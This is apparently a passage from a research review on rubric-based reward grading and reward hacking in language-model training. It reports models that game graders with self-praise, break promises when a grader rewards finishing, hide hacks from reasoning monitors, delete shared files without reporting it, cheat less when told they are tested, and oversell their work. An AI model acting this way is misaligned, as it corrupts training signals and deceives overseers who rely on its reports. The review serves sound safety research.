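Within each of the four runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when the panel's score had peaked. Still, using the measure to decide when to stop training had only a small practical benefit. In three medical runs with the weak grader, stopping at the measure's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training grader's peak.

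The measure probably works because the model could already follow a rubric included in its instructions. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when its instructions included the medical rubric and 0.25 when they didn't. Training with the weak grader never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. But the measure compares the policy only with its own attempts to follow the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

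### When the rubric leaves something out

The panel also compared the original model with the medical model trained using the strong grader. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
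|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In a sample of 500 medical prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including facts, disclaimers or stylistic features, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Listing what a good answer about ibuprofen should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. After training, answers were nearly three times as long. The share of criteria they met for including something rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

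Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. When an answer to a given prompt met more of the "contains" criteria, it tended to include more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The rating scale for factual correctness counted errors, so it penalised long answers even if each sentence was as reliable as before, though a patient may still be worse off with more errors.

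A stronger training grader also reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the science model trained with the stronger grader still won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when they were graded without the rubric.

A rubric can also be based on too literal a reading of the request. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* gives the example of a user who writes "improve my Spanish". A rubric based on the literal wording rewards beginner vocabulary lists, whatever the user needs. The paper's rubric writers therefore read several answers and restate the user's intention in their own words before writing criteria.

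### How well the panel matches people

The results so far all depend on a panel of AI graders. To check it, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. Panel members' macro F1 scores, which weight "met" and "not met" equally, ranged from 0.79 to 0.81. The strong training grader scored 0.80 and the weak one about 0.75.

By the experts' standard, the strong training grader was as accurate as the panel. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the grader's new credits, but some of those credits may have been correct. The experts marked answers from older GPT-4 models, not answers that training had shaped to score well with a grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors, describes an experiment in which policies trained with more capable graders learned to fool both the training grader and the judge used for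 evaluation.

The evidence for the rubric-design failure is weaker because no person compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The researchers also ran each set-up only once and didn't repeat this comparison with their larger models.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same collection of medical rubrics with a newer grader, and found an even larger failure. They argue that ordinary rubric rewards measure only recall, the share of the desired content that an answer covers. Their remedy adds precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

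$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that covers 80% of the rubric (recall) using only a quarter of its sentences (precision) scores 0.38, while one with 60% recall and 60% precision scores 0.60. A reward based on recall alone would rank the first answer higher.

The grader decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to criteria. For each criterion, it divides one unit of credit among the sentences that address it, so four sentences with the same warning get a quarter each. It then sets a threshold and counts sentences with less credit as unnecessary.

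The table shows results on medical prompts. GPT-5.4 made the final comparisons with the original model without using the rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length (original = 1) | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
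| Coverage, with more weight on faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 3.7 | 8.5% |
| Overall preference over the original | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| Recall and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

Adding the two general criteria, which required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, barely helped. These rubrics have about 26 criteria per prompt, so two more may have little effect on the score. An all-or-nothing criterion also can't separate better long answers from worse ones when they all fail it.

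The preference figures depend heavily on the instructions given to the final grader. Ryu and colleagues first used the Scale AI team's instructions, which told graders to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. They then tried different instructions on some of their models. The win rate of one variant of their method, whose answers were 2.8 times as long as the original's, rose from 21% to 89%. The main method's win rate rose from 68% to 85%.

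The researchers didn't report the second test for the ordinary rubric reward, so its 3.1% may reflect the instructions as much as the answers. The increase in length and the fall in precision are stronger evidence that something went wrong.

A rubric can still be the better reward, even when the graders judging the results don't use it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two such graders both rated every rubric-trained system above a counterpart rewarded only for retrieval (finding relevant documents), though by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

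### Planting a bias to see how a policy finds it

Real graders have many overlapping biases, so researchers can rarely tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced known biases by adding 0.5 to the rubric score of any answer with a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a blessing, a fixed layout and praise of the answer itself. They tested each feature on two datasets with a 4-billion-parameter model.

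The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature was already common in good answers. On health questions, blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 68. For self-praise, which had 0.57 times the odds of appearing in good answers as in bad ones, it began at step 460. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training that rewards good answers also makes their other features more common.

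Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. A general test could miss this harm. On the other dataset, the self-praising model did much worse than the unbiased one at following instructions (23.7 against 33.3) but slightly better on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark (10.5 against 8.5). The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's AI grader gives higher scores for some of the same features.

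They also built an AI agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation, without access to the planted bias. It identified when exploitation began in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. The comparison covered only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

Models also learn to praise themselves when nobody has planted a bonus for it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to copy answers from a teacher model that could see the rubric, then applied reinforcement learning. When asked for a physics derivation, the model wrote that it had provided one, added "The response meets the rubric criteria," and got full marks without giving the derivation. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75% of the model's science answers. When the grader re-marked the flagged answers with instructions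 to ignore these claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The researchers largely avoided this by changing the first stage. The student model wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token instead of complete answers to copy. The search then flagged only 1.7% of answers. Regrading lowered the score from 0.894 to 0.889, but it could hardly have fallen further because the researchers regraded only the flagged answers. In their main comparison, GPT-4o-mini applied the stricter instructions to every answer. In science, the new method then led by 0.735 to 0.682 with the smaller model and by 0.829 to 0.815 with the larger.

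### Leaving out criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. If a policy learns that opening with a bulleted list satisfies "well organised", it can do this for every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable.

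The researchers trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge on separate benchmarks. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

| Test | Training | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
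| Science | Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 with the full rubric. The peak scores were close, so a developer who knew when to stop training would do about as well with the full rubric. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop.

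The choice of criteria to drop also matters. If two criteria require nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Grouping near-duplicates and dropping them together gave better results. A method that gave more weight to criteria on which answers differed did worse than no intervention, averaging 27.0 in medicine. It may have concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

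*RAR^2* (2026) has the grader mark each criterion several times and drops those with unreliable verdicts. This method beat others on three benchmarks and brought the training signal closer to expert assessments. It can remove random grading errors, but it would miss consistent ones, such as a grader crediting empty claims every time.

### Rubrics written by AI systems

Language models wrote most of the rubrics in these experiments, because experts can't write tens of thousands of them cheaply. Qin and colleagues tested such rubrics on 169 tasks whose questions call for a firm conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. One model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. A second reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score highly, and a third marks that answer alongside an honest one. A final model checks the designed answer against a certificate listing the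 claims the evidence permits. The rubric fails if the designed answer is dishonest and scores at least as high as the honest one.

One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no trials of prevention. The rubric, written by a Claude Sonnet model, gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if the lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. An answer that gave this figure scored 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be derived scored 36.

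Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of the 150 tasks in the main test. On 45 harder tasks, which the researchers chose because earlier rubric writers had failed on them, the failure rate ranged from 36% to 98%. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the rate from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5.

These rates don't predict how often training would go wrong. The researchers didn't train a policy, and their attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to find the rubric's weaknesses from the scores it receives. The rates also depend on which model does the final check. With the same 45 rubrics and answers, three checking models found failures in 33%, 67% and 76% of cases.

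Better source material can improve AI-written rubrics. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writer had reference answers and 32.0 when it didn't. But training the rubric writer can make its rubrics less specific. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), reinforcement learning made a model's rubrics less like those of experts. General qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish.

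In the test by Qin and colleagues, rubrics that followed the certificates never failed on the 45 harder tasks. But to write such a rubric, someone must already know which conclusions the evidence supports.

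## Does a high score show that the model pursues the intended goal?

Even a perfect rubric, applied by a grader that never made a mistake, would leave one problem. A grade depends on the answer a model gives, not on why it gives that answer. Training on good grades could produce a model that tries to do the task, or one that works out what its grader rewards and supplies that. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. (Words such as "believes" and "wants" are shorthand here for what a model's behaviour depends on.)

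### Why good grades are weak evidence

One model might answer according to what is true and useful, and another according to what it expects the grader to like. If a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, and the grader knows the two drugs can interact, both models will warn the user and get full marks.

Bayes' rule shows how much a score $s$ can reveal about which kind of model produced it:

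$$\frac{P(\text{grade-seeker} \mid s)}{P(\text{helper} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{grade-seeker})}{P(s \mid \text{helper})} \times \frac{P(\text{grade-seeker})}{P(\text{helper})}$$

If both models are equally likely to get that score, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the test doesn't change the odds, however high the score is.

The helper and the grade-seeker behave differently only where the grader is wrong or where the grade-seeker thinks nobody is grading. Suppose the grader rewards the wrong answer on 2% of training prompts. A perfect helper gets full marks on 98% of prompts and a perfect grade-seeker on all of them, so training favours the grade-seeker. A more accurate grader reduces this advantage but doesn't reverse it.

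Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported many cases of hacking in OpenAI's o3 and concluded that the problem was general. But a model can hack without seeking reward. For example, it can skip difficult software tests out of habit, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave perfectly as long as its grader is good.

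### Giving a model new beliefs about its grader

If a model is reward-seeking, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research.

Telling the model what the grader likes doesn't work well as a test, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

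The researchers instead trained models on about 4,600 invented documents for each claim about the grader. These were news articles, memos and academic papers written as though the claim were true. They described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI system acting on it, because the model might then have copied the behaviour.

Changing only one of a model's beliefs still leaves its goal ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and begins to write more of them. It may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must agree with the law and began using comprehensions.

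To avoid this, the researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. One copy learned that the grader wants a feature $f$, such as comprehensions, and that another party wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of outputs with feature $f$, $G$ stands for the grader, $D$ for the other party, and the subscripts for what each one prefers. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. One that always follows the other party has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

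When combining results, Højmark and colleagues mostly used the difference in log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$ for a rate $R$, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move far in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 10% is 8 points and a rise from 50% to 84% is 34, but each multiplies the odds by a little over five.

### What happened as o3 was trained

The researchers tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The beliefs concerned three coding-style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

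Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the grader opposed. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader's preferences in particular. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

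Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the work. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

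| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it was given any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, even though the leadership in that case wanted the task finished. A developer who tested the model only in settings where it expected to be graded on honesty would get a very reassuring result.

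The late checkpoint's gap was also much larger than the early one's in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

### Checks on models with known aims

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's public-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps showed each copy favouring the party it was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since that copy still favoured users more than the original model did.

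A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Averaged over the three parties opposing the grader, the gap for comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had become reward-seeking faster.

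The o3 results come from a model without safety training, so they don't show how often the released o3 broke promises. But gpt-oss-120b had a 33-point gap before Redwood trained it, which suggests that a released model can be somewhat reward-seeking too, at least about coding style.

### What the gap can't show

The test doesn't show whether a model wants good grades for their own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals or gaining influence later. Both kinds of model would follow the grader in the experiment, but they could behave very differently once grades no longer affected them, because a model that wanted grades only as a means would have no reason to keep pleasing the grader.

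Another possible explanation is that a model treats the grader as evidence of what OpenAI really wants, because OpenAI built it and an organisation's stated wishes can differ from what it rewards. The documents say plainly that the leadership disagrees with the grader, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A gap near zero is hard to interpret because it could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't adopt the new beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, and in complex tasks, models sometimes failed to use what they had learned. More capable models may also notice that someone has implanted a belief.

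Differences between the documents, such as in how believable they are, could bias the size of a gap. They are less of a problem for measuring how the gap grows during training, because every checkpoint learned from the same documents. But the evidence for that growth comes from a single training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks.

### When a penalty hides the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search it for signs of cheating. For example, an o3 checkpoint asked for a random odd number noted in its reasoning a stray line describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. But models don't always write down such reasoning. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

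Training can widen the difference between what a model writes and what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

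Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it mentioned 80 and left out 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would see a fall of about 10%, and one who counted hacking-related words would see a fall of 61%, even though the model was cheating more.

In a comparable run where the training signal didn't take the reasoning into account, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. Google cites this case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

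A model's reasoning can become misleading during training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. One plausible explanation is that the penalty kept the wording close to that of the model before this training, which had mostly written about solving problems honestly.

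### Does learning to cheat spread?

A model that learned only a list of tricks would be easier to correct than one that had learned to look for whatever scores well. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested which of these a model learns. They used invented documents to teach a model about a set of biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases from the documents that this training had never rewarded. It had apparently learned to do whatever it had been taught that reward models score highly. But the documents had described those biases, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would discover new ones by itself.

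Training a model on minor cheating can also lead to more serious cheating. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples of reward hacking that did little harm. Its rate of successful hacking then rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking caused serious harm. When they trained it only on tasks without oversight, its rate of hacking rose from 23% to 50% on tasks where hacking required evading oversight. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the behaviour carry over.

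Researchers agree less about whether reward hacking leads to other kinds of misbehaviour. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* compares two of the main experiments. In Anthropic's experiment, a model that learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and programming-contest problems. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but misbehaved in other ways only on some tests and in some runs.

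### Does learning to behave well spread too?

If a flawed training signal can change behaviour far beyond the training tasks, perhaps a good one can too. For *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of training.

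The model with the added material did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. When the researchers used only health conversations, the model also improved on tests outside health. When they left out health and science, it still improved on health questions graded using physicians' rubrics.

The improvements also persisted when the researchers tried to undo them. Prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona did less damage to it than to the comparison model, while prompts asking for better health answers helped both about equally. When the researchers then trained the model on bad medical advice, its health answers deteriorated somewhat less than another model's, and its behaviour outside health deteriorated far less. But that other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general.

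These results are evidence against the view that training on grades teaches only narrow tricks. They are weaker evidence against reward-seeking, because most of the measures of improvement were also graded tests. A model that had become better at guessing which answers earn high grades for honesty and safety would also improve on many benchmarks, and it might ignore a harmful persona because it expected a low grade for adopting one.

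Resistance to harmful training is harder to explain this way, because a model that sought only high grades should start giving bad advice once the grader rewards it. A fair version of this test would compare the model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Are the newest models cheating less?

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

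The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated. The figures come from Faisal, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
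| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data, and it checks what agents do instead of relying on their own accounts. The results show that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in a capable model. But they compare different models at a single point in time, so they can't show by themselves that cheating has fallen.

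*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment from November that tested Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut. The prompt appeared both with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
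| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line telling the model that it was being tested, the newer version's rate was 46 percentage points lower than the older one's. Without it, the difference was 23 points, so half of the apparent improvement depended on that line. The other half may be real, or it may partly result from the newer model recognising the test without being told.

The author did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and used the line on only one task. Across a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two tied in Gray Swan's test. The author also found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions and exploited weaknesses in the grading of a task not designed as a trap. A low cheating rate on one test may therefore be weak evidence about other tests or other forms of dishonesty.

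### Two explanations for less visible cheating

When visible cheating falls, the model may have become less inclined to cheat, or it may have learned to avoid cheating where it expects someone to notice. Fable 5.2's results suggest that both can be true of the same model.

The contrary results are strong enough that developers shouldn't assume concealment. The training by Jagadeesh and colleagues improved behaviour on subjects it didn't cover, and several models in Gray Swan's test rarely cheated even though the items were private. The o3 and Gemini results show that concealment and honesty that depends on the grader can happen, but they come from a model without safety training and from a small run with a faulty penalty. There is good evidence that newer models cheat less on tests, but much less evidence about how they behave when they don't expect to be tested.

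Developers can get some of that missing evidence by keeping a task the same and changing what the model believes about oversight. A model that is simply less inclined to cheat should cheat equally rarely in every version. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to cheat depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success would earn points. This is also evidence against the idea that the model cheated out of habit.

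Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, hide problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks and on those that a program can't easily check. This could be because such tasks are harder, or because training rarely caught these faults there. If cheating has really declined, experts who examine the work closely should find fewer faults on these tasks too, not only on tasks with automatic tests.

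Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which it wrote nothing about one. In Claude Fable 5, reducing the internal signal associated with graders changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. A model can know about a grader without trying to satisfy it, but if reducing this signal made a well-behaved model start cheating, its good behaviour had depended on the grader.

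Researchers could run the contrastive-belief test on successive versions of a model, alongside ordinary tests of cheating. If cheating and the grader gap both fell, the model would probably have become less inclined to cheat. But if cheating fell while the gap stayed large, its good behaviour would probably depend on what it thought its grader wanted. The researchers would first need to confirm that each version had accepted the new beliefs, since a model that recognised the documents as false could also show a small gap.

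## How can checking a sample justify trust in the unchecked cases?

Experts can't check every answer that a training signal scores, but they can audit a sample. A good result justifies trust in the unchecked answers only if the sample resembles them in the ways that affect the signal's accuracy. Medicine has long faced a similar problem, because clinical trials often measure something that changes quickly, such as cholesterol, instead of an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as survival.

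### What medicine learned about substitutes

Doctors call a quick measurement of this kind a surrogate endpoint. About 60% of the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved over the past two decades relied on one, and most of these surrogates lacked strong evidence that they predict a benefit to patients. Both statements are from *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, a 2026 guide to good practice that Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues wrote for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics.

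The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, is the standard example of a plausible surrogate that failed. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs to suppress those beats. The trial's researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, the death rate among patients assigned to encainide or flecainide was more than twice that of patients assigned to a placebo (63 of 755, compared with 26 of 743).

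In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that would rule out such failures:

$$Y \perp W \mid X, S$$

Here $W$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate, $Y$ the outcome that matters, and $X$ what doctors know about the patient beforehand. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Among similar patients with the same surrogate value, knowing who took the drug should not further help predict who survives. The CAST drugs broke this condition because they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, a harm that the count of irregular beats didn't capture.

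Before CAST, doctors had a reasonable biological argument and a correlation among patients: those with fewer irregular beats tended to live longer. They lacked trial evidence that treatments that reduce irregular beats also reduce deaths. Bujkiewicz and colleagues rank this trial-level evidence highest, above correlations among patients and biological plausibility. To get it, researchers collect many randomised trials and test whether each treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome.

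Official standards for such evidence differ. Germany's assessment agency is the only agency that sets a minimum correlation, while guidance for its English counterpart, NICE, puts more weight on how uncertain the resulting predictions are. Agencies also advise against assuming that a surrogate validated for one kind of treatment works for another. Bujkiewicz and colleagues discuss an assessment of nivolumab, a newer cancer immunotherapy, that relied on a relationship found in trials of interferon.

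### From drugs to training runs

For an AI developer, a training run or a new prompt is the treatment, the grade is the surrogate, and the benefit to users is the outcome. Comparing grades with expert verdicts answer by answer, as the alternative annotator test does, is like comparing the surrogate with the outcome patient by patient. This comparison doesn't show whether a change that raises grades also makes the system better.

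Schultzberg (2026) proved in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that neither kind of evidence implies the other. Suppose Prentice's condition holds in every one of a developer's past experiments, but answers with higher grades helped users more in half of them and less in the other half. The developer then can't tell from a rise in the average grade whether the next change will help users. Conversely, every change could raise grades and user benefit by the same amount even if a single answer's grade was unrelated to how much that answer helped its reader.

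A developer therefore needs a record of how each past change affected grades and how it affected users in an A/B test. The relationship between the two effects will usually look weaker in the record than it is, because both are noisy estimates. In Schultzberg's worked example of a customer-support agent, the true effects have a squared correlation of 0.6. Noise accounts for 20% of the variation in measured grade effects and 50% of the variation in measured user effects, so the squared correlation in the record is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Developers can correct for this if they know how noisy each estimate is.

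Even after this correction, the grades replace few A/B tests. Suppose the developer wants at most a 10% chance that a change launched without an A/B test fails to help. In the example, the grade must then rise by at least 2.94 percentage points. Only 14% of changes meet that threshold, and another 6% score badly enough to reject without a test. The other 80% still need an A/B test.

Bias in the grader can also reverse the apparent effect of a change. Suppose a grader correctly identifies 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. If those rates held for both versions of a system, a true improvement of 2 percentage points in the share of good answers would look like one of 1.7. But suppose 65% of the new version's answers are good and the grader identifies only 87% of them, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The grader then misses another 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, and the improvement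 looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more answers the same way would make the developer more confident that the new version is worse.

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes from the news site Upworthy. An AI grader rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. After correcting for noise, a change's effect on the grade explained only 2.3% of the variation in its effect on clicks. The grade would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale to justify skipping an A/B test, so the method sent every change to one. This is weak evidence about grading in general, because a clear headline may satisfy readers without making them click, but it shows that a precise grade can be useless for predicting a different outcome.

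### Calibrating grades on a labelled sample

A grade can also mislead because its scale is wrong. If the answers a grader marks 8 out of 10 deserve a 6 on average, a developer can read each 8 as a 6. Calibration makes this correction across the whole scale, using a small sample of answers that have both a grade and a reference judgement.

Economists use a similar method to predict slow outcomes. In 2019, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measurements into a surrogate index, which is the average long-term outcome of people with the same early results:

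$$f(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

Researchers learn $f$ from people whose long-term outcomes they know, then apply it to people whose long-term outcomes they don't know yet. For example, Athey and colleagues could estimate a California job-training programme's effect on employment over nine years using only employment in the first year and a half.

Landesberg (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, applied the idea to AI graders. Here $S$ is a cheap grade, $X$ can include the answer's length, and $Y$ is an expensive reference score. The estimate of a policy's average quality is

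$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i,X_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in L}\big(Y_i - f(S_i,X_i)\big)$$

The first term is the average predicted score over all $n$ answers. The second is the average residual, the gap between the reference score and the prediction, over the $m$ answers in the labelled set $L$. For each labelled answer, the prediction comes from a version of $f$ fitted without that answer, since a model predicts its own training data better than it predicts new data.

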